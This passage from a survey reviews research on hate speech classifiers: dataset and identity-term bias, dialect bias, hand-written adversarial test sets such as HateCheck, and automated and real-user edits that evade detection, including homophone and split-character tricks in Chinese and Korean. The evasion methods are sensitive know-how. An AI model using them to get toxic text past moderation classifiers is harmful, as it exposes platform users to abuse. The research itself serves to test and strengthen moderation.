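A classifier could also score well on this collection by recognising a few people's favourite subjects and phrases. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account had written 99% of the racist ones. Two other research groups had reported good results on the same collection after giving their classifiers information about the author. That information would probably help much less on a platform where abuse comes from thousands of accounts.

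### Why results did not carry over

Gröndahl and colleagues had already found in 2018 that performance depended far more on the choice of data than on the classifier's design. They used four collections, which were Wikipedia comments, Waseem and Hovy's tweets, a small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims, and Davidson's tweets with the offensive and harmless ones merged into a single class. Their classifiers had a macro-F1 of 0.70 to 0.86 on the kind of data they were trained on and 0.11 to 0.51 on the other collections. When every design was retrained on the same collection, the best and worst scores differed by at most 0.07.

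The lowest macro-F1 scores, 0.11 to 0.14, came from networks trained on tweets and tested on Wikipedia comments. These networks were apparently flagging nearly everything. About 12% of the comments are attacks, so a program that flags every comment would score about 0.10, while one that flags none would score about 0.47.

Wiegand and colleagues reported more encouraging results. Their classifier scored 0.86 when trained on Wikipedia comments and tested on general tweets, and 0.85 in the opposite direction. A classifier can therefore transfer between sites when both samples are near-random and both sets of labels cover abuse in general.

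Mismatched labels probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. The Wikipedia classifiers scored only 0.37 and 0.38 on Davidson's tweets, where a crude insult counts as non-hateful. This fits the earlier finding that four of five classifiers marked most tweets that were only offensive as hateful. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that labels in the two-class collections captured offensiveness more than hate. But the Wikipedia raters could count a crude insult as a personal attack, so some of the lost points come from differing definitions rather than classifier mistakes.

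### Identity terms

Judging by vocabulary is more damaging when the words name a group of people, since people need those words to describe themselves. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) lists scores that Perspective gave in August 2017: 0.20 for "I am a man", 0.57 for "I am a gay man", 0.80 for "I am a black man" and 0.87 for "I am a gay black woman".

Researchers at Jigsaw traced such errors to the training data. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic Wikipedia comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same rate held throughout, the share of comments with "gay" that were toxic was roughly

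0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

With a threshold of 0.5, a model using only this information would flag every comment containing the word. This could happen even if the raters made no mistakes, because the collection had too few harmless comments containing the word.

Dixon and colleagues therefore added harmless passages containing the worst-affected terms, taken from Wikipedia articles. For each term, they added passages until toxic texts were as common among those with the term as in the whole collection. They balanced short and long texts separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the networks were sensitive to length. In total, they added 4,620 passages to the 127,820 original comments. They trained a control model with 4,620 random passages instead.

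To measure the effect, they put identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]", which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term *t* they compared the false-positive rate FPR*ₜ* with the overall rate and added up the gaps:

Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

The sum is zero if the model treats all terms alike. It fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the chosen passages and rose slightly, to 77.7, with the random ones, so the improvement did not come from having more data. The AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959.

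That repair is easy, but it left about 70% of the unevenness in place, and it works only for terms that someone has listed. Jiang and Vosoughi queried Perspective again in 2020 and found that some of the sentences from 2017 scored better, but they still found similar false positives. Dixon and colleagues pointed to "white" and "black" as harder cases because people use these words in many contexts.

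### Black and white on a chessboard

On 28 June 2020 YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's channel, one of the most popular chess channels, during a podcast with the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. It restored the channel within 24 hours without a specific explanation. Radić speculated that talk of "black against white" had triggered the block.

Nobody outside YouTube could check that, but Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, tested whether such a mistake was plausible. They ran two hate speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. The one trained on Davidson's tweets flagged only 1.25% of the comments, and the one trained on posts from a white supremacist forum flagged only 0.43%. The researchers read 1,000 of the flagged comments and found that 82.4% were harmless, 11.9% were hate speech and the rest were unclear. One of the harmless comments begins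 "White's attack on Black is brutal" and later predicts the fall of the black king.

In another test, the researchers computed word associations from the chess comments and asked which word relates to "white" as "slave" relates to "black". The answer was "slave" again, whereas in comments on Fox News and CNN videos it was "slavemaster". Chess players use the two colours as interchangeable names for opponents, and a classifier could not learn that usage from tweets or a racist forum.

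The 82.4% is consistent with a low false-positive rate. In a separate check of 100 comments flagged by the tweet-trained classifier, 87 were harmless. If that share held for everything it flagged, the classifier wrongly flagged about 7,400 comments, or 1.1% of the total. Most flags were wrong largely because hate is so rare under chess videos. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh inferred from reading the comments that chess terms may have caused the errors, but they did not test this directly. They could have done so by replacing "White" and "Black" with the players' names and scoring the comments again.

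### When the labels themselves follow vocabulary

Adding harmless examples helps only if raters recognise them as harmless. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. Some words that are rude in other varieties of English are ordinary in this dialect. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" means the same as "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score of 6%.

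The researchers used a program that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words. In Davidson's collection, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a 0.42 correlation with the label "offensive". They then trained a neural network on the collection. Among test tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, the network classified 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white users. On a larger collection with different labels, the corresponding rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.

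Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. The network trained on Davidson's tweets was more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, presumably because raters had labelled most of those tweets offensive and its predictions usually matched their labels.

Because a dialect estimate doesn't establish who wrote a tweet, Sap and colleagues also used 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The network labelled tweets by African American authors offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors. Treating this gap as bias assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) supports the main result, finding that classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets tended to flag African American English more often.

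Sap and colleagues also tested whether raters would judge tweets differently with more information. For each of 1,351 tweets, they gathered five new ratings from people who saw only the tweet, five from people who also saw its likely dialect, and five from people who also saw the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers to whether the tweet could offend anyone fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when raters saw the dialect and 30.1% when they saw the race. On a scale where "maybe" counts as half, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both cases. Answers to whether the tweet offended the raters personally differed significantly only when they saw the race.

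The experiment is good evidence that labels depend on what raters know about the speaker, but weaker evidence of how far raters would change their minds unprompted. Raters in both informed conditions were told that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so some may have just followed that guidance. Three quarters of the raters were white, and the writers and their intended readers were not consulted. Raters' own attitudes also affect labels, but the dialect result alone shows that a classifier can reproduce its training labels accurately and still misjudge the speech.

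### How good a cue is vocabulary?

These cases may be exceptions, as there is good evidence that toxic comments usually do contain toxic words. In *ToxCCIn*, Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021) assumed that a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic word or phrase. They used 10,000 toxic news comments in which three people had marked the toxic parts, and only 528 comments had nothing marked.

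They also built a hard test that included harmless comments with words such as "stupid" and "troll". A classifier that adds up word weights had a macro-F1 of 0.826, slightly above an ordinary BERT network's 0.813. A BERT network that was also trained on the marked passages, and scored each comment by its highest-scoring word, reached 0.891. The marks seem to have helped because people made them in context, so the network could learn when "stupid" is an insult.

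But the 95% of comments with a marked part came from a set already known to be toxic, so the figure is relevant to recall, not precision. Such figures also depend on the sample. In Wiegand and colleagues' table, the share of abusive posts with a listed word ranges from 33% to 77%. Even the higher figures may overstate how well vocabulary identifies abuse, because raters might notice abuse more readily when it contains an abusive word. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail for sarcasm and metaphor.

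Errors also do more harm when they keep falling on the same people, even if the average error rate is low. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments would occasionally inconvenience everyone if the errors were random, but if most of those comments came from gay people describing themselves and Black users talking to friends, these users might be unable to take part at all. Vocabulary is a reasonable way to choose which comments a moderator reads first, but a poor basis for removing comments automatically.

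### What later data changed

Later dataset builders tried to fix the samples. Jigsaw's researchers followed their template sentences with a large set of real comments labelled for the identities they mention, which Borkan, Dixon and colleagues described in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) reports that models trained on a mix of datasets were more robust than models trained on the best single dataset, even with the same amount of data. Abuse without abusive words remained a gap, and Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder argued in *Implicitly abusive language* (2021) that the design of existing datasets made it hard to learn.

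Even with better samples, it can be unclear what the labels mean. For *Harmful Language Datasets* (2023), Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked new raters to judge 1,000 texts from older collections, including Davidson's, under five definitions. A classifier trained on Davidson's hate speech labels matched the new raters' judgments on 75% of his texts when they judged toxicity, but on only 64% when they judged hate speech by his definition. It had apparently learned something closer to toxicity than to hate speech. The raters often disagreed with one another and the samples were small, so the exact gap is uncertain.

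The study also found that classifiers did not always do best on familiar data. A classifier trained on Facebook posts agreed with the raters about toxicity on just 50% of other posts from the same collection, while one trained on Davidson's offensive tweets agreed with them on 83% of those posts.

*DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) compared the written definitions of six datasets with the behaviour of models trained on them. Davidson's definition covers incitement to violence, expressions of hatred and insults to a group. On simple test sentences, models trained on Davidson's dataset of tweets did well only on incitement to violence.

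Newer models can receive a definition of hate speech in their instructions, but this may not free them from the labels of 2017. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) includes definitions assembled from parts for this purpose. One part excludes attacks on someone's personality or opinions, even if the attacks are offensive.

Giving a model a written definition does not reliably improve its agreement with the labels. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) gave seven models the definition belonging to each of four collections. In 28 comparisons, agreement rose significantly in 8, fell significantly in 8 and showed no clear change in 12. The definition changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts, but not consistently toward the labels. Classifiers trained on a single collection still lost up to 54 points of macro-F1 when tested on other data, although the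 largest losses came on sentences written to expose weaknesses.

Separating offensive posts from hateful ones is also still difficult. One of the four collections uses Davidson's three classes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts in it as hateful. GPT-6 Sol's macro-F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.64 for a simple classifier that weighted words and character sequences. The simple classifier was trained on that collection's labels and GPT-6 Sol was not, so it may have scored higher more because it had learned how those raters applied the labels than because it was better at identifying hate speech.

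## Since 2019: test sets written by people to find the failures

A classifier can score well on the collection it was trained on by learning patterns specific to that collection, as happened with the tweets about football. From 2019, several research groups asked people to write texts that classifiers would get wrong, instead of relying on texts they happened to find. They used some of these texts to retrain classifiers and kept others as permanent tests.

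### Workers who try to beat the classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) made a game of finding failures in a BERT network that was trained on Wikipedia comments and had an F1 of 0.83 on offensive comments. Crowd workers tried to write messages that the network would classify as safe but that would not be OK to send in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. They saw immediately how the network classified each message and could earn up to five points, with two tries for each. Once the researchers had 1,000 successful messages, they retrained the network on them and began another round. From then on, the original network and the newest one both had to misclassify a message as safe for it to count.

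The game got harder. Workers averaged 4.56 points in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

For comparison, the researchers also collected 3,000 ordinary offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. About 18% of these contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 1% to 3% of the messages from the game. The word "not" appeared in 3% of the ordinary messages and 10% of those from the third round of the game. In a blind reading of 100 ordinary messages and 100 from the first round, the first-round messages more often contained figurative language (19% against 11%) and more often required knowledge of the world (14% against 8%), such as knowing that many cultures find eating cats offensive.

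After three rounds, the retrained network had an F1 of 0.68 on test messages from the game, while a network retrained on ordinary messages reached only 0.42. But on Wikipedia comments, the first network's precision fell from 85% to 71%, while the second still had 82%. A likely reason is that the workers wrote only offensive messages. The researchers took the new harmless examples from friendly small talk, and a network would learn little from those about harmless messages that look offensive.

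In a final round, workers saw part of a conversation and added an offensive reply. Their average rose to 2.89 points, although they faced the strongest network so far. Their replies no longer had to be offensive on their own. In one conversation, a person mentions working at a gas station, and the worker's reply is about needing to follow a dream "to not work in a gas station". A BERT network that received the conversation separately from the reply had an F1 of 0.66 on such replies, compared with 0.59 for one that received only the reply. A much simpler classifier, which averages the words it receives, did worse with the conversation than without it.

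### Changing a few words to reverse the label

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained their first classifier on about 469,000 posts from 11 existing collections. Twenty trained annotators then spent four rounds trying to fool it and its successors with harmless texts as well as hateful ones. They produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

From the second round on, half the entries were small rewrites that reversed the label of another entry. An annotator could make a hateful sentence harmless by replacing "black people" with "the local council", changing an insult into praise, or adding a negation, as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". A model trained on both versions has to learn to tell them apart by the words that differ.

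| Round | What annotators did | Entries | Share that fooled the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote anything that might fool it | 11,157 | 54.7% |
| 2 | Worked from a list of known weaknesses | 9,996 | 34.3% |
| 3 | Adapted hateful posts found online | 9,950 | 27.8% |
| 4 | Did the same for one assigned group each | 10,152 | 27.7% |

The error rate halved and then stopped falling. Vidgen and colleagues argue that this rate understates the improvement because the annotators were also getting better at finding failures. The test scores support this argument. On entries from the fourth round, the first network had a macro-F1 of 0.61 and the last had 0.76. Some of the remaining errors may not be errors, since agreement among the annotators fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

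The kind of training text mattered more than the amount. A network trained only on the second round's roughly 8,000 training entries scored 0.75 on the fourth round, far above the first network, which was trained on 469,000 posts. A network trained only on the first round, which had no reversed versions, scored 0.52. The reversed versions may have helped a great deal, but the second round also introduced the list of weaknesses, and the researchers did not test the two changes separately. The test entries also came from the same project, which favours networks trained on its entries. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers tested on entries from annotators whose work was not in the training data, so about half of the entries in later tests came from such annotators.

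### HateCheck

Entries written to fool one network are a poor guide to which abilities another network lacks, so Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a fixed set of cases sorted by the ability each one tests. They collected ideas from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. One interviewee described people who quote a hateful remark to criticise it, "but that will get picked up by the system". The researchers kept 29 of 59 candidate tests, 18 with hateful cases and 11 with harmless cases that resemble them. They left out humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful.

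Most cases come from templates such as "I hate [group]", which a program fills in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Every group therefore appears in the same sentences. The 460 templates produced 3,495 cases, and the researchers wrote another 406 individually. Five trained annotators judged each case. Fewer than four agreed with the intended label on 22 of the 3,901 cases. The researchers removed these cases and all others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

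The researchers tested two BERT models, one trained on Davidson's tweets and one on a larger Twitter collection, and two commercial services, including Perspective. The table shows the percentage of cases each system classified correctly on selected tests. The researchers tested Perspective in December 2020, before Jigsaw rebuilt the model, using its identity attack score with a threshold of 0.5.

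| Test | Correct label | BERT, Davidson's tweets | BERT, larger collection | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of a group | Hateful | 89 | 91 | 99 |
| Praise for a group | Harmless | 22 | 53 | 54 |
| Negated hate | Harmless | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 27 | 33 | 16 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | Harmless | 29 | 30 | 18 |
| Slur used as an attack | Hateful | 60 | 41 | 66 |
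| Reclaimed slur | Harmless | 40 | 33 | 28 |
| Swearing at nobody | Harmless | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | Hateful | 70 | 59 | 89 |
| Spaces between letters | Hateful | 44 | 38 | 74 |
| Numbers for letters | Hateful | 48 | 44 | 68 |

A program that flags every mention of immigrants gets "I hate immigrants" right and "I love immigrants" wrong, while a program that never flags anything does the opposite. To get both right, a program has to take the verb into account. On the two tests these sentences come from, Perspective flagged 99% of the hateful cases and let through 54% of the harmless ones. SiftNinja, the other commercial service, flagged 8% of the hateful cases and let through all the harmless ones.

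Perspective did worst on negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", where it was right 4% of the time. It was also wrong about all 51 harmless uses of three reclaimed slurs. Its result on swearing was near-perfect. This test used Perspective's identity attack score, which is meant for attacks on people because of who they are, so a curse word alone should have little effect on it. The earlier finding that one curse word can push a friendly sentence above 0.8 concerned the toxicity score.

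The two BERT networks had macro-F1 scores of about 0.70 on held-out tweets, but those scores were a poor guide to their performance on HateCheck, where they classified 63% and 60% of cases correctly. Flagging every case would have been right 69% of the time, because 69% of the cases are hateful. In sentences identical except for the group named, the network trained on Davidson's tweets was right 35% of the time about women and 69% to 74% of the time about each of the other six groups.

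### Emoji

HateCheck's cases contain no emoji. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) wrote 3,930 cases for *Hatemoji* to fill that gap, including altered versions in which the emoji or the words change. In one test, Perspective recognised 98% of the hateful sentences when they named the group in words but only 14% when an emoji stood for the group. It recognised none when emoji also replaced the threat or the insult.

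Perspective also made the opposite mistake, flagging harmless sentences. In a test of threats, it flagged 94% of the sentences in which a weapon emoji replaced the verb. When the researchers replaced the threat with something friendly, it still flagged 80%. Perspective apparently responded much more to the name of the group than to the emoji, so the 94% alone would have overstated how well it recognized threats.

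Kirk and colleagues then added three rounds about emoji to the four rounds of *Learning from the Worst*. The network's F1 on the new entries rose from 0.49 to 0.77 after one round of about 2,000 entries and did not improve after that. Its F1 on text without emoji barely changed. An older problem remained, however, with plain sentences that contain no emoji, such as "My new manager is a woman". The network classified only 45% of them correctly after one round of retraining and 43% after two.

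### Successors in other languages

HateCheck's templates are in English, and translating them changes what they can test. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but has no tests for reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. A good score on it therefore doesn't show that a classifier can handle reclaimed slurs, one of the hardest tests in the English version.

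*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with local experts choosing the groups and slurs. OpenAI's o3, the best of the twelve models tested, had an F1 from 0.80 in Thai to 0.89 in Indonesian. DeepSeek's model scored only 0.66 to 0.77. Across models, performance was again weakest on counter-speech, and negation was difficult too.

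Language models can also write the cases. For *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), GPT-3.5 wrote messages for most of the original tests, and a second model checked them. This produces more varied sentences than filling in templates, but people still need to check the results. Ng and colleagues had native speakers rate a sample of cases written by a language model, partly on whether each case tested what it was meant to. The average score on that question ranged from 0.47 out of 1 in Indonesian to 0.70 in Thai. A classifier may therefore fail a case for reasons unrelated to the ability the case was meant to test.

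### Newer models on the old tests

In 2025, some language models did worse on counter-speech than Perspective had in 2020. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Llama-3 misjudged 94% of the cases that quote hate to condemn it, and two other models misjudged 77% and 85%.

The best models of 2026 classify nearly all HateCheck cases correctly. Paschalides and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.976 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.974 for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models from Chinese companies and reported balanced accuracies between 0.95 and 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hateful cases and on harmless ones. By the same measure, Perspective scored 0.69 in 2020 and the two BERT networks scored 0.56 and 0.57.

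The remaining errors are more common in some kinds of cases than others. MiniMax M3.1 Flash misclassified 27 of the 173 cases that quote hate to condemn it, including some where its explanation identified the hateful words as a quotation. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 13 harmless cases about Black people, 8 of which contained a reclaimed slur.

Wang and Song also found that two of the four models still missed hate against women more often than the same hate against other groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike of one individual, but labeled the same sentence about trans people hate speech. The model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but the verdict changed when only the name of the group did.

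Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not clearly narrow the gap. Hy4 also missed more hate against immigrants when given the definition, which mentions national origin but not immigration status, sometimes on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants.

Other errors are disagreements about what counts as hate speech. All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, and 24 of these, such as "You are human garbage", were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck does not count as protected. The models called that sentence hate speech, which is wrong by HateCheck's definition, but the sentence is still toxic.

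### How much a good score proves

HateCheck's cases average nine words, and each has one clear label. Real comments are often longer and less clear, and may depend on a conversation or a picture. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness, and that HateCheck should complement tests on real posts rather than replace them. Kirk and colleagues likewise call such tests a minimum standard. Bad results are still informative, because a classifier that flags "No Muslim deserves to die" has a fault however well it does elsewhere. But a developer can't use a score of 97% to show that a classifier works well on real comments.

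The last network from *Learning from the Worst* got 95% of HateCheck right, up from 60% for the first network, but its macro-F1 on the project's own fourth-round entries was 0.76. Vidgen and colleagues also warn that the 95% may overstate the network's performance. In the second round, their annotators worked from a list of weaknesses much like the ones HateCheck tests for, and 21 of the entries match HateCheck cases apart from capital letters and punctuation.

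GPT-6 Sol shows a similar pattern. It scored 0.976 on HateCheck, 0.897 on entries from *Learning from the Worst* and only 0.68 on ordinary comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. The ordinary comments are labeled less reliably, which accounts for part of the difference. But these are the kind of comments moderators deal with, and the HateCheck score is a poor predictor of how well the model classifies them.

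The overall score also depends on how many cases of each kind the researchers wrote. Counter-speech makes up 8% of HateCheck, but they did not choose that share to match its frequency online. The score also doesn't measure the precision a moderator would see, because hate is far rarer on most forums than in HateCheck, and most harmless comments are easier to judge than the harmless ones in HateCheck.

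Pairs are useful mainly because they force researchers to include harmless cases. Counting how often a model gets both sentences of a pair right adds little information. Wang and Song found that this share almost exactly equaled the accuracy on the original sentences multiplied by the accuracy on the altered ones.

HateCheck is public, so its cases may be in the training data of newer models. Paschalides and colleagues could not rule this out for the models they tested. Deliberate training on the cases distorts the result. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained models on some kinds of HateCheck case and found that performance fell on the held-out kinds and on ordinary hate speech data. Still, accidental exposure probably doesn't explain all of GPT-6 Sol's score, because the model did noticeably worse on the entries from *Learning from the Worst*, which have been public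 for about as long.

Röttger and colleagues suggest that people keep adding to the collections, which would also keep them up to date with new slang. The projects that tried this were expensive. Vidgen and colleagues needed 20 trained annotators over four months, experts to settle disagreements, and a website that immediately showed the network's classification. Kirk and colleagues add that writers can run out of ideas and start to enter unrealistic or easy examples.

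## Since 2019: automated edits, edits by real users, and the defences against them

Writing test messages by hand is slow, so since 2019 many researchers have automated the search for edits that fool a classifier. A program can alter thousands of existing texts, but it can't determine whether people would still find them toxic.

### What counts as a successful edit

Let *s*(*x*) be the score of a text *x*, and *τ* the threshold. An edit that turns *x* into *x′* fools the classifier if

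*s*(*x*) ≥ *τ* and *s*(*x′*) < *τ*, while people judge both *x* and *x′* toxic.

*CRYPTEXT* (2023) distinguishes such adversarial examples from perturbations, which are any altered versions of a text, whether or not the verdict changes. A test on perturbations measures how often a classifier misjudges altered text, whereas an attack searches for at least one version of each text that the classifier misjudges. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly flagged texts for which the search succeeds. This rate is usually much higher than the error rate on perturbations.

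Searches succeed so often because a text has so many readable versions. Suppose a comment has ten words and each can be written in five ways that readers would still understand. That gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions. A classifier that judges 99.9% of them correctly still gets nearly 10,000 wrong, and the search has to find only one of these. If the program also receives the classifier's score after each change, it can use that score to choose the next one.

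The condition about human judgment is the hardest to check. Replacing an insult with a compliment also lowers the score, but that lower score is correct. People can't rate every version a program tries, so researchers use automatic checks instead, such as a limit on the number of changed words or a second network that estimates how similar two sentences are. These checks are imperfect, because "you are a genius" and "you are an idiot" differ by only two words and have the same grammar.

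### Attacks by program

Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, tested an attacker who cannot query the target. Their program tested its edits on one classifier, and the researchers then ran the altered tweets through others: two BERT networks, a group of three other networks that voted, a list of offensive words, and Perspective with a threshold of 0.5. The program replaced words with substitutes learned partly from deleted tweets that the classifiers had failed to flag.

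On the tweets collected by Zampieri and colleagues, the share of offensive tweets that a target classifier detected fell by 11 to 46 percentage points, depending on the classifier and the attack. On a second collection, it fell by 33 to 69 points. Perspective detected 97% of the offensive tweets in that collection before the edits and 54% on average afterwards. An attacker can therefore get many offensive tweets past a platform's classifier without having access to it.

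With one version of the attack, the first of the two BERT networks lost 26 points on average and the second lost 37, although the second had been more accurate on unaltered tweets. Rusert and colleagues suspected that the second lost more because its preprocessing deleted common words such as "the", which left it with less context once the attack had changed the offensive words.

Crowd workers then checked 50 altered tweets and found 70% easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals. By majority vote, 31 of the 50 kept their meaning, 17 kept part of it and 2 lost it. In one of the two, the program had turned an order to shut up into a meaningless phrase about walking. The workers did not rate whether the tweets were still offensive, so some of Perspective's 43-point fall may come from correctly classifying tweets that had become milder.

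*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem. Its attack, ToxicTrap, swaps words for synonyms and alters characters, and it can query the classifier it targets. The paper tested it on two networks trained on about 1.5 million comments from a Jigsaw collection and on a BERT network trained on Davidson's tweets. The recommended version of the attack succeeded on about 99% of the toxic comments and 72% of the toxic tweets, with fewer than 50 queries per text on average.

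The networks trained on comments may have been easier to fool because only about 5% of their training texts were toxic, compared with 83% of the tweets. It probably takes less editing to make a network trained mostly on harmless text classify a toxic text as harmless.

ToxicTrap checks meaning automatically by requiring a minimum similarity score and replacing a word only with one of the same part of speech. Bespalov and colleagues also set a limit of 10% on changed words, although the average on tweets was 19%. Some of the published examples passed these checks but were no longer toxic. In one, the program replaced a slur with "child". The researchers noticed that this way of choosing words tended to lose the insult, and recommended another. But the recommended version changed "shitty arena tour" to "lousy arena tour", which a classifier could reasonably label harmless.

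These examples don't fully account for a success rate of 99%. ToxicTrap also replaced "The village idiot" with a similar insult, and the toxicity score fell from 93% to below 1%. Still, the rate is best read as an upper limit on how often the attack makes the classifier miss text that readers would still find toxic.

### What real users write

People who disguise words online rarely use a program to do it. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million real texts by looking for words that sound alike and differ by only a few characters. Some users repeat letters or add hyphens. Others capitalise part of a word to bring out a second meaning, as in "democRATs". The capitals turn a neutral name into an insult, and a classifier that converts all text to lower case cannot detect them.

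Le and colleagues then checked whether people ever write the altered words that three earlier attack programs produce. TextBugger, which imitates typing errors, came closest to what people write. At least 50 Reddit users had written 52% of its variants of five common swear words. But only 7% of its variants of some 3,000 offensive words appeared in 34 million news comments. The other two programs mostly use accents and look-alike characters. People had written about 3% or less of their variants on Reddit and under 0.3% in the news comments.

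Only 56% of the spellings that Le and colleagues had collected from real texts appeared in news comments, so a variant's absence there does not prove that nobody writes it. But crowd workers and professional annotators who compared altered comments in pairs also judged the ones with collected spellings to be closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person. They recognised "stuupid" as something people write, but not "sutpid".

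Spellings from real users still affect classifiers, though how much depends on how the spellings are chosen. Le and colleagues replaced random words in 200 toxic comments with spellings collected from real users, then tested Perspective on the comments. Its reported precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of the words altered and to 0.82 with half. It fell to 0.12 when a program searched for the most damaging edits, using both the collected spellings and TextBugger's. Since all 200 comments were toxic, "precision" here presumably means the share that Perspective flagged.

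The 0.82 figure better reflects what a forum would see from users who alter words out of habit or for emphasis, while 0.12 better reflects what it would see from someone motivated to alter text with a program. Few comments on an ordinary forum have half their words altered, so even 0.82 is probably too low for casual edits.

*NoisyHate* (Ye and Le, 2023) turned edits by real users into a public test set and found that they still fooled BERT, its close relative RoBERTa, and Perspective. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) generated nine kinds of edit automatically and describes NoisyHate's edits as milder than its own. Automated edits therefore overlap with what people write, but they include many forms that hardly anyone uses and are more severe on average.

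### Chinese and Korean

Most of these edits depend on the alphabet. Chinese writers can instead replace many characters with others that sound the same, or split many into parts that are characters themselves. For example, 树 ("tree") can be written as 木又寸.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, applied eight kinds of edit to 2,533 toxic sentences. Four native speakers rated the readability of the edited sentences from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded those that scored below 3. Nine language models then judged the remaining 20,087. The table gives the average readability rating and the share of toxic sentences the models recognised when instructed in Chinese, averaged over all nine.

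| Edit | Readability | Recognised as toxic |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86% |
| Traditional characters for simplified ones | 4.5 | 90% |
| Full pronunciation in Latin letters | 4.4 | 79% |
| Characters in a different order | 3.8 | 77% |
| Emoji for characters | 3.9 | 74% |
| Characters split into parts | 3.5 | 69% |
| Characters that look similar | 3.7 | 69% |
| First letters of the pronunciation | 3.5 | 57% |
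| Characters that sound the same | 4.2 | 51% |

The models fail most clearly on characters swapped for others that sound the same. People read these sentences more easily than most of the others, yet the models missed about half of them. The low figure for first letters is weaker evidence against the models, because initials can be ambiguous even to people. For example, "SR" can stand for the Chinese word for killing someone or the word for a birthday.

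The language of the instructions also mattered. GPT-4o recognised 73% of the altered sentences when the instructions were in Chinese and 44% when they were in English. Newer models have since overtaken all nine, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform.

Yang and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini by retraining it on only 10 altered examples. Its recognition of split characters rose from 59% to 98%, but its false-positive rate on ordinary harmless sentences rose from 3% to 31%. On a forum with 10,000 comments, 5% of them toxic and disguised with split characters, the original model would flag about 550 comments, of which about 53% would be toxic. The retrained model would flag about 3,400, of which about 14% would be toxic.

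Including ten examples in the instructions, without retraining, worked better. GPT-4o-mini detected 87% of the sentences with split characters, and its false-positive rate rose only to 4%. However, native speakers who read its explanations found that it had misinterpreted 73% of the sentences they checked for this edit. In one case, it read the parts of the character for "monkey" as the character for "dog". It had apparently learned to treat odd-looking text as suspicious, which is unreliable on a platform where people also alter harmless text for fun.

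In Korean, each written syllable is a block of two or more letters, so a writer can change one letter in a block and keep roughly the same sound. Korean readers also tolerate unusual spacing and some changes in the order of syllables. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) derived rules from altered reviews on travel and map sites. They applied two to four kinds of edit to each of 2,294 pairs of one toxic and one neutral sentence.

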